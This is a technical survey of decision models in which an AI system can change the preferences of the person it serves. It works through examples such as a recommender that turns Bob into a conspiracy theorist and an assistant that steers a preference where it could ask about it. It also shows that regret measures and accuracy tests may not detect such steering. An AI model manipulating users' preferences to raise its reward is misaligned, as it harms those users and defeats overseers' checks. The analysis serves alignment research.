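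In Bob's case, only inaction meets the criterion. Each step of conspiracy theories lowers natural Bob's total, so any policy that ever shows them is worse for him than inaction. In the five-step run, showing them just once lowers his total from 50 to −60. Influenced Bob values inaction at −500, the lowest value of any policy, but the criterion only rules out policies that are worse for him than inaction.

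*Constructive Alignment* objects that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD, and that the criterion would often recommend inaction in practice. The second point is fair, and Carroll and colleagues make it themselves. The first is too strong, because inaction can fail the Pareto part. In one of their examples, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, but all of Taylor's possible selves think either career is better than staying stuck. ParetoUD therefore requires the system to encourage one of the careers and rules out inaction. Such agreement is likely to be rarer when a model has many preference states, since all of them must agree.

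*Constructive Alignment* instead proposes several constraints. One of them, reflective endorsement, allows a policy only if the person's dissatisfaction with the run, judged from their final preference state, stays within a set limit. This constraint alone cannot decide Bob's case, because both policies pass it. Influenced Bob endorses a run full of conspiracy theories, and natural Bob endorses a run without any. The paper's separate limits on how far a system may shift someone's preferences would have to rule out the conspiracy theories.

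### Putting θ in the state

Even with θ in the state of an ordinary MDP, someone still has to decide which evaluation the MDP's single reward function returns. In one of the two readings that Carroll and colleagues consider, it returns the person's evaluation at the time. The proposal is then the same as real-time reward, which favours converting Bob by 300 to 50. This reading also needs a reason to evaluate each step by θ rather than θ′, the preference state that follows it. If θ′ were used, converting Bob would earn 100 at the first step and 500 over the run.

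If the proposal doesn't specify what the function returns, the enlarged MDP has no defined objective, just like a DR-MDP without a U. The DR-MDP is clearer because it keeps each preference state's evaluation separate, but it is no more powerful, as the paper's Theorem 2 shows.

The theorem says that for any DR-MDP and any U(ξ), there is an ordinary MDP with exactly the same optimal policies. The proof constructs it as follows:

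1. The state at step t contains the whole history so far: (s₀, θ₀, a₀, …, sₜ, θₜ).
2. Each transition adds the latest action and the new world and preference states to that history.
3. The reward is 0 at every step except the last, when the system receives U(ξ).

Each run's total reward then equals its score under U, so the same policies are optimal. For example, with final reward and five steps of conspiracy theories, the system receives 0 on each of the first four steps and 500 on the fifth.

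Including the full history in the state makes the state space very large. Bob's problem has only two preference states, but a five-step run has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 possible histories at which the system must act, and a thirty-step run has more than a billion. Some objectives don't require the full history. For real-time reward, the state only has to include the current θ. For final reward, it is enough to add a running total for each preference state, since the last one reached determines which total counts. Carroll and colleagues leave open the general question of which objectives allow a smaller state space.

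Theorem 2 shows how to represent a chosen U as an MDP, so that standard planning methods apply in principle, but it doesn't show which U to choose. The choice also isn't visible in the resulting MDP, which assigns 500 to Bob's run without recording that natural Bob would have given it −500.

The theorem covers only objectives that score individual trajectories, which leaves out some of the eight objectives. ParetoUD compares the expected totals of whole policies, and constrained real-time reward restricts the probabilities of preference states. Neither is a function of a single trajectory, so the construction does not apply to them directly.

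### Diana's personal trainer

Carroll and colleagues argue that the structure of a problem cannot determine the right objective. They support this with a second story that has the same mathematics as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which leaves her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. Tired Diana values inaction at 10 and a nudge at −100. Energised Diana values inaction at −100 and a nudge at 100, even for times when she is tired.

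Diana's case differs from Bob's only in the names, yet many people would judge Bob's by his natural preferences and reject the conspiracy theories, but judge Diana's by her energised preferences and accept the nudges. A rule based only on structure has to treat the two cases alike. Real-time and final reward lead to influence in both, given enough steps, while initial reward and ParetoUD lead to inaction in both. Privileged reward can give the intuitive answer in each case, but only because the designer privileges the natural self for Bob and the energised self for Diana.

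The argument depends on those intuitions. Someone who thinks the trainer should respect tired Diana's wish to be left alone will want inaction in both cases and see no conflict. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nudging her may be paternalistic, and they assume the conflicting answers for the sake of argument. Their conclusion holds if even one pair of cases has the same structure but different right answers, and it is hard to believe that none does.

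A deeper reply is that the model leaves too much out. Perhaps the conspiracy theories are false, or Diana signed up for the trainer because she wanted someone to push her. If such facts explain why the cases differ, they belong in the states or the rewards, and including them would distinguish the two cases. Carroll and colleagues concede that their argument relies partly on this incompleteness, but answer that designers will find it very hard to elicit everything relevant, especially as reward values, and may well learn the same numbers in cases that call for opposite decisions.

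A richer model could distinguish Bob from Diana, as the reply says. A designer could add a variable for whether the person asked for the influence, and write a U that permits influence only when they did. But the variable has no effect until U uses it, and deciding that consent matters more than, say, the truth of what the system shows people is again a choice about whose judgment should count. A designer might make that choice by hand for a system with one narrow task. But a social media recommender can influence people's hobbies, travel plans and politics, so its designer would need a rule that handles cases nobody has described in advance.

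## Comparison with drifting, multi-objective and time-inconsistent decision processes

Several older decision processes also let rewards vary, and they come with objectives that a designer might borrow to avoid choosing a trajectory objective. But all of these models except the last already fix whose judgment counts, and in most of them the agent cannot affect whatever makes the reward change.

### Rewards that change on their own

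A non-stationary MDP has a different reward function and transition function at each step. *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2020) defines it as a tuple (S, A, T, r, p), where T is the number of steps, and r and p are sequences containing a reward function rₜ and a transition function pₜ for each step t. The time step determines the reward function, as θ does in a dynamic-reward MDP. If Alice likes salads in March and burgers in April, r contains reward functions that favor salads followed by ones that favor burgers, and the assistant's actions cannot change their order.

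Researchers usually measure success in these models by regret, the gap between what the agent earned and what a benchmark would have earned. Static regret uses the best single policy as its benchmark. *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL* (2025) points out that this may be unrealistic when the environment keeps changing, and uses dynamic regret instead, whose benchmark changes too. Murphy defines dynamic regret as the expected value of

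Σ [ rₜ(sₜ, a*ₜ) − rₜ(sₜ, aₜ) ], summed over all the steps

where aₜ is the agent's action and a*ₜ is the action of the policy that is best for the MDP in force at step t.

Suppose Alice gets a weekly reward of 1 from salad and 0 from a burger for five weeks, and the reverse for the next five. An assistant that always orders salad earns 5. No single order repeated for ten weeks earns more, so its static regret is 0. Its dynamic regret is 5, because switching to burgers in week six would have earned 10. An assistant that switches to burgers a week late earns 9 and has a dynamic regret of 1.

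To prove that an algorithm keeps dynamic regret low, researchers have to assume a limit on how much the environment changes, called a variation budget. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses separate budgets for rewards and transitions. The reward budget covers any change in the rewards, whatever the cause.

All three non-stationary papers treat low dynamic regret and high total reward as the same goal. They are the same when the benchmark doesn't depend on the agent's actions, but in Bob's case it does. Suppose the benchmark is the best action at each step by Bob's standard at that step. If the system shows Bob conspiracy theories for five steps, the benchmark gets 10 + 4 × 100 = 410 and the system gets 300, so its regret is 110. If the system does nothing, it and the benchmark both get 50, so its regret is 0. Converting Bob therefore gives higher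 total reward than leaving him alone, but also higher regret.

Regret is not a reliable safeguard, however. The 110 comes entirely from the first step, which natural Bob dislikes. If natural Bob gave the first showing a 10, the same as doing nothing, both policies would have a regret of 0, and we could not use regret to distinguish a system that converts Bob from one that leaves him as he is.

### Hidden modes

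In a hidden-mode MDP, the environment switches among a few modes. Each mode is an ordinary MDP with the same states and actions but different transitions and rewards. The agent cannot see the switches (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments*, 2020), so it has to estimate the current mode from past observations. Every hidden-mode MDP has an equivalent POMDP in which the mode is the hidden part of the state (*Multi-Agent Informational Learning Processes*, 2020).

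A recent version, in *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2025), has the tuple

(S, A, (pₑ), (rₑ), γ; E, q)

where E is the set of modes, pₑ and rₑ are the transitions and rewards in mode e, and q is a Markov chain that gives the probability of each next mode from the present one. One of the paper's examples is autonomous driving, where congestion, weather and road closures change which decisions are best.

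The mode e corresponds to θ, and the family rₑ closely resembles the R_θ of a DR-MDP. One could use the tuple to evaluate a step in one mode under another mode's rewards, but the usual objective counts only the rewards of the current mode, which amounts to real-time reward. This is clearly right for a car, since it doesn't matter that today's route would have been a poor one in yesterday's weather. When the modes represent a person's changing rewards, however, using only the current mode's rewards is a substantive decision about whose judgment counts.

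The chain q also does not depend on the agent's action. If an engineer fits a hidden-mode model only to weeks in which the assistant soothed Alice's worries, the model attributes her whole lapse rate to Alice, so a planner that uses it has no reason to stop the soothing.

Reinforcement learning researchers have noticed this gap. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) calls a change passive if past actions do not affect it, active if they do, and hybrid if both kinds occur together. Passive change corresponds to drift and active change to influence. The paper aims to predict how well a new policy would perform from data that another policy produced. Its setting covers the transition function of a DR-MDP, but it takes the measure of performance as given, so it does not address which reward function should be used to evaluate the policy.

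### Weights set from outside

A multi-objective MDP replaces the single reward with a vector of rewards **R**(s, a), one for each objective. A weight vector w specifies how much each objective matters, and the value of a policy π is w · V^π, the weighted sum of its expected total rewards. Natarajan and Tadepalli (2005), in *Dynamic Preferences in Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, let the weights change over time, so the weights correspond to θ.

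Their method stores the policies it has learned and each policy's expected total on each objective. When the weights change, the agent starts from whichever stored policy scores best under the new weights and improves it from there. Suppose one mining policy earns 10 in ore and −6 in fuel, and another earns 4 and −1. With both weights at 1, they score 4 and 3. If the weight on fuel doubles, they score −2 and 2, so the agent switches to the second policy. A small number of policies may cover the infinitely many possible weights well.

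*Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) trains one neural network that takes the objectives' weights as an input. Each update uses the current weights and a random earlier set, so that the network does not forget what it learned for old preferences. In the test problem, a cart collects two ores from five mines, and the weights represent the ores' prices. Seven regions of possible weights each have a different best policy. The cart's sales never affect the prices. A large mining company could not assume this about its own sales, and an assistant that talks to Alice every day cannot assume that it has no effect on her preferences.

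The same notation can express the rewards of any DR-MDP with finitely many preference states. Each reward function R_θ is an objective. At each step, the objective for the person's current preference state has weight 1 and the others have weight 0, so the weighted sum is the person's real-time reward. For Bob, doing nothing has the reward vector (10, −100) and showing conspiracy theories has (−100, 100). The weights are (1, 0) while he is natural and (0, 1) once he is influenced.

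What usually fails is the assumption that the weights come from outside. Whether it holds depends on the trajectory objective:

- Initial reward and privileged reward use one preference state throughout, so the weights never change.
- The weights pₜ(θ) in natural shifts reward do not depend on what the system does, so the designer can calculate them in advance. It is a multi-objective MDP with changing weights, even if the system influences the person.
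- Real-time and final reward fit only if θ is fixed or drifts. If the system influences θ, it also influences the weights.
- ParetoUD needs the vector of expected totals but no weights.

In the first two cases the state may still have to include θ, because the person's condition can affect what happens next in the world.

Carroll and colleagues compare choosing U to choosing weights for multiple objectives, since both require a value judgment. In their view, the main difference is that the run itself can determine which objectives should be used to evaluate it. If an engineer ignores this and treats Bob's weights as something the system cannot affect, the system serves whatever weights Bob has at the time. It leaves natural Bob alone, but if he becomes a conspiracy theorist by chance, it shows him conspiracy theories from then on, which keeps him a conspiracy theorist. The system influences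 Bob even though it does not consider that influence when planning.

Buet-Golfouse and Pahwa (2023), in *Robust Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Preferences*, model how preferences change and plan in an enlarged state space. Such a state could also include preference weights that change in response to the agent's actions. If each step's reward were computed with the weights at that step, the result would be a DR-MDP under real-time reward.

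### Rewards that depend on history

When objectives are combined in a weighted sum, the reward an agent has already earned doesn't affect what it should do next, but it can when they are combined in other ways. If a policy is judged by the smaller of its two reward totals, an agent with totals of 3 and 1 should work on the second objective, and one with totals of 1 and 3 should work on the first, even if the world is in the same state. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain) therefore includes the time and the reward accumulated so far in the equation that determines the best action.

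Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove treated the general case in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996). Their model is a tuple ⟨S, s₀, A, Pr, R⟩, where s₀ is the starting state, Pr gives the transition probabilities, and R assigns a reward to the whole sequence of states so far. In *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011), Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues describe a care robot that should make sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours, so whether giving a pill now is good depends on when the patient last took one.

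Adding enough of the past to the state makes the reward Markovian again. In a smaller example from Thiébaux and colleagues, there are two states, and the agent gets a reward only the first time it reaches the second. One extra bit, which records whether the agent has already reached the second state, turns the two states into four. The reward then depends only on the present state, and every policy for the enlarged MDP corresponds to a policy of equal value for the original problem.

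Histories cannot all be written out in full when there are infinitely many of them, as *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces* (2017) observes. Researchers therefore describe the rewarded behaviour in a temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "previously" and "since", and a program translates the description into an MDP. The 1996 method looked for the smallest equivalent MDP, which takes a lot of computation in advance. A 1997 method is faster but produces a cruder translation.

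Theorem 2 of the DR-MDP paper uses the same device. For Bob under real-time reward, one bit is enough, recording whether the system showed him conspiracy theories at the last step. The agent's actions affect this bit, so the model includes influence in a sense. But a history-dependent reward does not distinguish a bit about the person who judges, like this one, from a bit about the thing he judges, such as whether the patient has taken a pill.

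### Reversals under an unchanged rule

Shefrin (2025) writes that when economists speak of changing utility functions, they typically mean that people appear to change their minds. For example, someone puts a task off until tomorrow, then puts it off again when tomorrow comes. The standard explanation doesn't require the person's values to change.

It goes back to Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. In his model, a person at date τ values a plan of consumption C by

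Φ_τ = ∫ λ(t − τ) · u[C(t), t] dt, taken over the whole period

The function u gives the utility of consuming C(t) at date t, and λ is a discount function that depends only on how far away that date is. The present date τ corresponds to θ and changes as time passes. Because u does not depend on τ, the person's tastes stay the same.

Strotz showed that the person will always want to keep to the original plan only if they discount exponentially, meaning λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k. The relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is then the same in 1957 as it was in 1956. With any other discount function, the person's earlier and later judgments conflict on some choices.

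A simple function of this other kind is quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which gives extra weight to the present. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, trace it to work by Phelps and Pollak in 1968. Up to a constant factor, the value of a plan at time t is

uₜ + β · Σ δᵏ uₜ₊ₖ, summed over k = 1, 2, …

where δ is an ordinary discount factor and β, when it is below 1, measures the bias toward the present. Take a task that costs 6 on the day someone does it and brings a benefit of 8 the day after, with β = 0.5 and δ = 1:

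On the day: −6 + 0.5 × 8 = −2

Planned a day ahead: 0.5 × (−6) + 0.5 × 8 = +1

The person plans to do the task tomorrow but then decides not to when the day comes. The cost, the benefit and the discounting rule are the same on both days.

Alice's two requests could have the same origin. If fast food gives her 6 in pleasure that evening and 8 in displeasure the next day, and she gives future outcomes half the weight of present ones, the meal is worth −1 to her the day before and +2 that evening. She would therefore ask the assistant in advance to refuse such orders, then ask it that evening to help. So a reversal alone is no evidence that the assistant, or anything else, influenced her preference state.

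*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) models the same phenomenon in an MDP by replacing the discount factor γ with a general discount function d. In its example, d(t) = 1/(1 + t), and the rewards are −1 for buying a gym membership, −16 for exercising and 30 for enjoying the results. Before joining, the agent values the full plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. After joining, it values the rest of the plan at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it buys the membership and then goes home without exercising, even though the reward function R stays fixed.

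Carroll and colleagues describe this tradition as using discounting to explain away apparent preference changes. They accept that it accounts for many of the choices economists study, but not for human behaviour more broadly. But they also define a person's reward function as the output of a learning method, which blurs the boundary between discounting and preference change. A method that assumes exponential discounting could return one reward function for Alice the day before and another that evening. The DR-MDP would then have two preference states where Strotz's model has one set of tastes. An assistant that needs her approval could also get it by choosing when to ask, without changing anything about her.

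### Naive, sophisticated and precommitted planners

A time-inconsistent person's behaviour depends both on the formula they use to value plans and on how they expect to behave later. *Periodic portfolio selection with quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2024) defines three kinds of investor, following distinctions that go back to Strotz. A naive investor makes the best plan by their present preferences and makes a new one each period. A sophisticated investor predicts what their later selves will do and chooses the best action given that behaviour. A precommitted investor makes one plan at the start and is bound by it.

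The difference can be large. Suppose someone with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 has to write a report within three days. Writing it has a disutility of 4 on the first day, 6 on the second and 10 on the third. The benefit comes later and is the same whichever day they write it.

On the first day, the naive planner compares a burden of 4 now with 0.5 × 6 = 3 for tomorrow, and decides to write the report tomorrow. On the second day, they compare 6 now with 0.5 × 10 = 5, so they wait again and write it on the third day, when the burden is 10. The sophisticated planner foresees on the first day that waiting would lead them to wait again on the second. They would then face the burden of 10 on the third day, which counts as 5 today, so they write the report immediately, at a burden of 4. The precommitted planner makes a binding arrangement on the first day to write it on the second, which counts as only 3 today.

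Sophistication does not always help. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that when the reward is immediate and the cost comes later, people who foresee their own weakness may give in sooner because they see less point in holding out. Models that assume sophistication also do not always give a single prediction. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) cites a result by Krusell and Smith that, in a standard model of economic growth, the game between a person's successive selves has a continuum of equilibria.

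Alice's first request is an attempt at precommitment, with the assistant as the enforcer. Strotz's everyday examples are insurance policies and Christmas savings clubs, which people use despite low returns. He thought people didn't precommit more often because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities. This uncertainty also makes Alice's request hard for an assistant to follow, because the next time she orders fast food, she may be giving in to temptation or may have changed her mind.

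This literature asks whose judgment should count. O'Donoghue and Rabin mostly compare outcomes on which all of a person's selves agree, much as ParetoUD does. In the example of writing a report, every day's self prefers having it written on the first day to having it written on the third. The selves disagree about the second day, which the first day's self likes best, because the second day's self would put off the writing. Strotz concluded that consumer sovereignty, the principle that people should get what they choose, has no meaning for such problems, because a person over time is "an infinity of individuals". In practice, he suggested trusting people's decisions about periods that begin a couple of years away.

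The formula includes no one who can change u or λ, though Strotz knew that such changes happen. He thought upbringing changes some people's tastes so much that they actually discount exponentially, while others only learn to plan as if they did and sometimes lapse. The 2026 paper on structural causal decision processes allows discount factors to vary, including through processes inside the model. If an assistant's actions can affect β, β belongs in the preference state.

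### What the choices reveal

Time inconsistency makes it harder to learn a reward from choices. Suppose an observer sees only that someone wrote the report on the third day. This fits a naive planner with β = 0.5. It also fits a time-consistent planner with β = 1 and a daily discount factor below 0.6, who gives the third day's cost less weight than the cost on either of the other days. The two planners had different plans on the first day, but the observer did not see them.

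Skalse and Abate prove a general form of this limitation. If an agent does not discount exponentially, even unlimited data on its behaviour generally does not determine R well enough to identify the best policy. Assumptions about how the agent plans can help. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) infers preferences using models of naive and sophisticated planners. In one example, someone stops at a donut store because she failed to predict that being close to it would tempt her. Her route is hard to explain by a preference for either donuts or the vegetarian café unless she is modelled as a naive planner.

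Asking about the same task at two distances in time can also help tell present bias from a change in reward. In the example with a cost of 6 and a benefit of 8, present bias makes the person refuse the task today and accept it for tomorrow, however often someone asks. If something had lowered the benefit as the person sees it from 8 to 5, the two values would be −3.5 and −0.5, and the person would refuse the task on both days. But asking at two distances does not detect influence on β. If an assistant lowered β from 0.8 to 0.5, the value of doing the task today would fall from 0.4 to −2, while the value of planning it would only fall from 1.6 to 1. Afterwards, the person would look like anyone else with a present bias. Only a record of their earlier choices would show the change, and it would not identify the assistant as the cause.

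### The models side by side

The table includes the DR-MDP for comparison.

| Model | Tuple or formula | What plays the part of θ | What moves it | Question it cannot represent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-stationary MDP | (S, A, T, r, p), with one rₜ and pₜ per step | The time step t | The passage of time | Did the agent cause the change in reward? |
| Hidden-mode MDP | (S, A, (pₑ), (rₑ), γ; E, q) | The hidden mode e | The Markov chain q | Would the mode have been different under another policy? |
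| Multi-objective MDP with changing weights | ⟨S, A, T, **R**⟩, with reward wₜ · **R** | The weights wₜ | Outside events, such as price changes | How do the weights respond to the agent? |
| History-dependent rewards | ⟨S, s₀, A, Pr, R⟩, with R defined on sequences of states | The relevant part of the history | The agent's actions and chance | Did the facts change, or the person's standard? |
| Time-inconsistent planning | uₜ + β · Σ δᵏ uₜ₊ₖ | The present date | The passage of time | Did someone change the person's tastes or discounting? |
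| DR-MDP | ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩ | The preference state θ | Drift, the agent's influence, or both | Which preference state should judge? (The designer answers this by adding U.) |

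## Assistance when the preference is hidden and changing

When the system chose whether to show Bob conspiracy theories, it could observe his current θ. A real assistant has to infer θ from what a person says and does. The standard model of this is the assistance game, in which θ is hidden but never changes. If θ drifts, the assistant also has to discount old evidence at the right rate. If the assistant can influence θ, it may do better by changing the preference than by learning it.

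### Turning the game into a POMDP

The reward that the two players share in an assistance game is R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where aᴴ is the person's action and aᴿ is the assistant's. Both players know how probable each θ is at the start. If the person follows policy π_H and the assistant follows π_R, the pair is worth

J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ) ]

θ has no time index here. The assistant's policy takes the whole history as input, because an action from long ago can still be evidence about θ.

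The problem becomes simpler once the designer has a model of how the person behaves. As Laidlaw and colleagues explain, Shah and colleagues showed in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) that finding the assistant's best response to a given π_H is equivalent to solving a POMDP with a single agent. The construction treats the person as part of the environment:

1. The full state is the pair (s, θ), and the assistant sees only s.
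2. At each step the person takes action aᴴ with probability π_H(aᴴ | s, θ), and the world moves in response to both players' actions.
3. The assistant observes aᴴ and the new world state, and updates its belief about θ.

The hidden-goal MDP already has this form because its tuple includes the person's policy. Fern and colleagues describe it as a collection of ordinary MDPs, one for each goal, that share their states. The assistant is in one of these MDPs for the whole episode and does not know which.

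In the worst case, this problem is as hard as a general POMDP, even though the hidden part never changes. Fern and colleagues proved that it is PSPACE-complete even if the world itself is deterministic. The hard cases in their proof are unusual, though, because the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help.

Simple methods do well with more sensible people. In a restricted version of the model, the person is competent, ignores unhelpful suggestions and accepts helpful ones, each of which earns a bonus of 1. An assistant that looks only one step ahead then falls short of one that knows the goal by, on average, at most the entropy of the goal distribution. With 1,024 equally likely goals, the entropy is 10 bits, so the assistant misses at most about ten bonuses on average, however long the episode is. This bound holds only if the goal is fixed, because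 a goal that can change may return to one the assistant has ruled out, and the losses can continue.

The solution also depends on π_H being right. An action is evidence about θ only if the person would have been more or less likely to take it under other preferences. If Alice buys a salad from a shop that sells nothing else, the assistant learns nothing about whether she wants to eat well. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* states formally that the assistant's change in belief depends on the person's entire policy, as well as on the action they took.

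A designer could instead choose both policies together, as if the person would follow instructions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this joint problem also reduces to a POMDP, with only |S| × |Θ| hidden states. But at each step, its single decision-maker has to choose both an action for the assistant and a rule specifying the person's action for every possible θ. According to *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), this gives |Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ| options. If the person and the assistant each have five actions and there are ten possible preferences, that is about 49 million options.

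Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, give a second reason to start from a model of the person: the joint solution may require more strategic reasoning than people are capable of. They instead model the person as Boltzmann-rational, planning for both players and sometimes telling the assistant part of the plan. A fixed model like this leaves out people who adapt to the assistant in return.

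### AssistanceZero

In Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game, the goal is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, by their count. A person and an assistant build on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each of which can hold one of ten types of block (counting air). Only the person can see the blueprint. Placing or breaking a block earns 1 if it brings the building closer to the blueprint and loses 1 if it takes the building further from it. The assistant has over 20,000 possible actions, though most are invalid at any given moment.

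Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns directly from rewards. The assistant learned to build almost nothing. Because it didn't know the goal, it placed most of its early blocks wrongly, and the shared reward also varied with what the person did. The clearest pattern in the data was therefore that placing blocks tended to lose points.

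AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. A neural network uses the history to estimate which type of block the person wants at each location and to predict the person's next action. It also proposes actions and estimates their long-run value. A tree search, adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero, then uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of actions.

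They first tested AssistanceZero on unfamiliar houses with a simulated person trained to imitate recordings of people. Alone, the simulated person completed 71% of the house and placed or broke blocks 200 times. Together, the simulated person and AssistanceZero completed 80%, and the simulated person placed or broke blocks 158 times. AssistanceZero built 27% of the house, while the best PPO assistant built 7%.

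The method needs a human model π_H, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight candidates against recordings of five people. Models that assumed near-optimal play predicted people's actions poorly and built much faster than people do. The model they chose combines imitation with planning. They then asked 16 people to build a house alone and with three assistants. Participants rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for one trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

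The number of possible goals is therefore no longer a reason to dismiss assistance games. But the network learns to treat the history as evidence about a fixed goal. In one case, the assistant built the walls too high, the person broke a block, and the assistant removed the rest of the extra blocks. A person who had wanted high walls and then changed their mind would have broken the same block. The assistant should do the rest of the building the same way under either explanation. But the explanations differ in whether the assistant had made a mistake, and in how much the person's earlier actions still reveal about what they want.

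### Tracking a preference that drifts

If θ drifts, the assistant has to allow for a possible change before it interprets each new choice:

b′(θ′) ∝ P(choice | θ′) × Σ D(θ′ | θ) · b(θ), summed over θ

Here b is the old belief, b′ is the new belief, and D is the law of drift. If θ is fixed, D does not change the belief, so only the evidence from the choice updates it.

Suppose there are two preference states, A and B, and the person's choice matches their preference 90% of the time. Each choice of A multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each choice of B divides them by 9. If an assistant believes θ is fixed, starts at even odds and sees ten choices of A in a row, it ends up with odds of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion to one. It then needs to see ten choices of B to get back to even odds.

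An assistant that allows for drift behaves very differently. The table shows its belief in A after the same ten choices of A and then varying numbers of choices of B. "Drift" is the probability that the preference switches to the other state at each step.

| Choices of B so far | Fixed θ | 1% drift | 5% drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.99 |
| 1 | above 0.999 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
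| 2 | above 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 3 | above 0.999 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.50 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |

With 5% drift, the assistant can never be more than 95% sure of the preference just before a choice, because the preference may have switched since the previous choice. In this example it is 94% sure, or odds of about 17 to 1. One choice of B divides those odds by 9, to about 1.9 to 1, which is a probability of 65%. More choices of A beforehand would barely change this result.

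The fixed-θ assistant becomes harder to correct the longer it watches. If someone who prefers A makes 100 choices, about 90 will be A and 10 will be B, a lead of 80 for A. If their preference then switches to B, the lead shrinks by 0.8 per choice on average, so the assistant needs about another 100 choices, as many as it saw before the switch, to get back to even odds.

Allowing for drift can also mislead the assistant. Even if a person's preference never changes, any two consecutive choices have a 1% chance of both going against it. When that happens, the assistant that assumes 5% drift will wrongly conclude that the preference has probably changed, while the fixed-θ assistant will barely change its estimate. Which assistant does better depends on how often the preference changes, which the assistant may not know. Choices can also shift because people are still learning what they like, which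 is the case *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies.

The household helper in *NOPA* adjusts to unexpected actions without a model of how the person's goal changes over time. It keeps a set of guesses about the goal, each with a predicted plan, and discards a guess when the person does something that is not in its plan. When no guesses are left, it draws new ones from a neural network that compares the current state of the home with its state at the start. The helper does not favor a guess for having been right for a long time, so it should drop an outdated goal quickly. But if the person laid the table for a dinner they have since cancelled, the laid table still counts as evidence that they want dinner.

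When preferences drift, the preference the assistant should learn also depends on which reward it serves. Under real-time reward, it should learn the current preference, θₜ, so the pair (s, θₜ) is enough for the hidden state. Under initial reward, it should learn the initial preference, θ₀, but the person's choices depend on θₜ, so it has to track both. Later choices are weak evidence of θ₀, so the assistant has to learn what it can about θ₀ early. With 5% drift, there is only a 56% chance that the preference at step 20 is the one the person started with, so even knowing the later preference perfectly would hardly help.

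### Asking or steering

Researchers like assistance games partly because uncertainty about θ gives the assistant a reason to behave well. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that it encourages the assistant to ask clarifying questions. It can also encourage caution. In the model of Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, the assistant learns the true reward function only at some later time. If it has a probability p of learning it at each step, then until it does, it should act as if each state s were worth

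(1 − p) × E[R(s)] + p × E[V*(s)]

where R(s) is the reward in that state, V*(s) is the most the assistant could earn from there once it knew the reward function, and both averages cover all the reward functions that might be the true one. The second term rewards the assistant for keeping its options open, like a restaurant that stocks ingredients for a range of possible orders.

These arguments assume that the assistant cannot change θ. Suppose a person has one of two preferences, with even odds, and the assistant serves them for ten steps. Each step is worth 1 if the assistant serves the right preference and 0 otherwise. Before it starts, the assistant can either ask the person which preference they have, which subtracts 0.2 from the total, or steer them to a preference it chooses, which subtracts 0.1. Both methods always work.

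| What the assistant does first | Real-time reward | Initial reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and guesses | 5 | 5 |
| Asks | 10 − 0.2 = 9.8 | 10 − 0.2 = 9.8 |
| Steers | 10 − 0.1 = 9.9 | 5 − 0.1 = 4.9 |

Steering scores higher than asking under real-time reward, because the assistant serves the person's current preference correctly at every step after either one, and steering carries a smaller penalty. Judged by the initial preference, the steered run scores 10 if the assistant happened to choose the preference the person already had and 0 if it chose the other one, which makes steering slightly worse than guessing.

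Changing θ can therefore substitute for learning it. The assistant loses reward when its actions don't match the person's preference, and it can fix this by correcting its estimate of the preference or by changing the preference to match its estimate. Only the first is possible in the original assistance game. After steering the preference, the assistant knows exactly what the person wants now but not what they wanted before. It would still get a perfect score on a test that measured only how accurately it could predict the person's current preference.

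The belief update has the same structure. To allow for influence, we replace D(θ′ | θ) with the influence law G(θ′ | s, θ, a, s′), so that the assistant's own action a enters the prediction of the next preference. The action should not also count as evidence about the person's goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn of this kind of mistake, in which an assistant that has not yet moved takes its own inactivity as evidence that the person's goal doesn't require its help.

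The penalty of 0.1 for steering is arguably too low, because it ignores how much people dislike manipulation. If the person's initial preference state put an extra penalty of 1 on being steered, steering would be worth 8.9 in real-time reward, and asking would be better. In this example, any extra penalty above 0.1 makes asking better, however long the run is, because both methods lead to perfect service afterwards.

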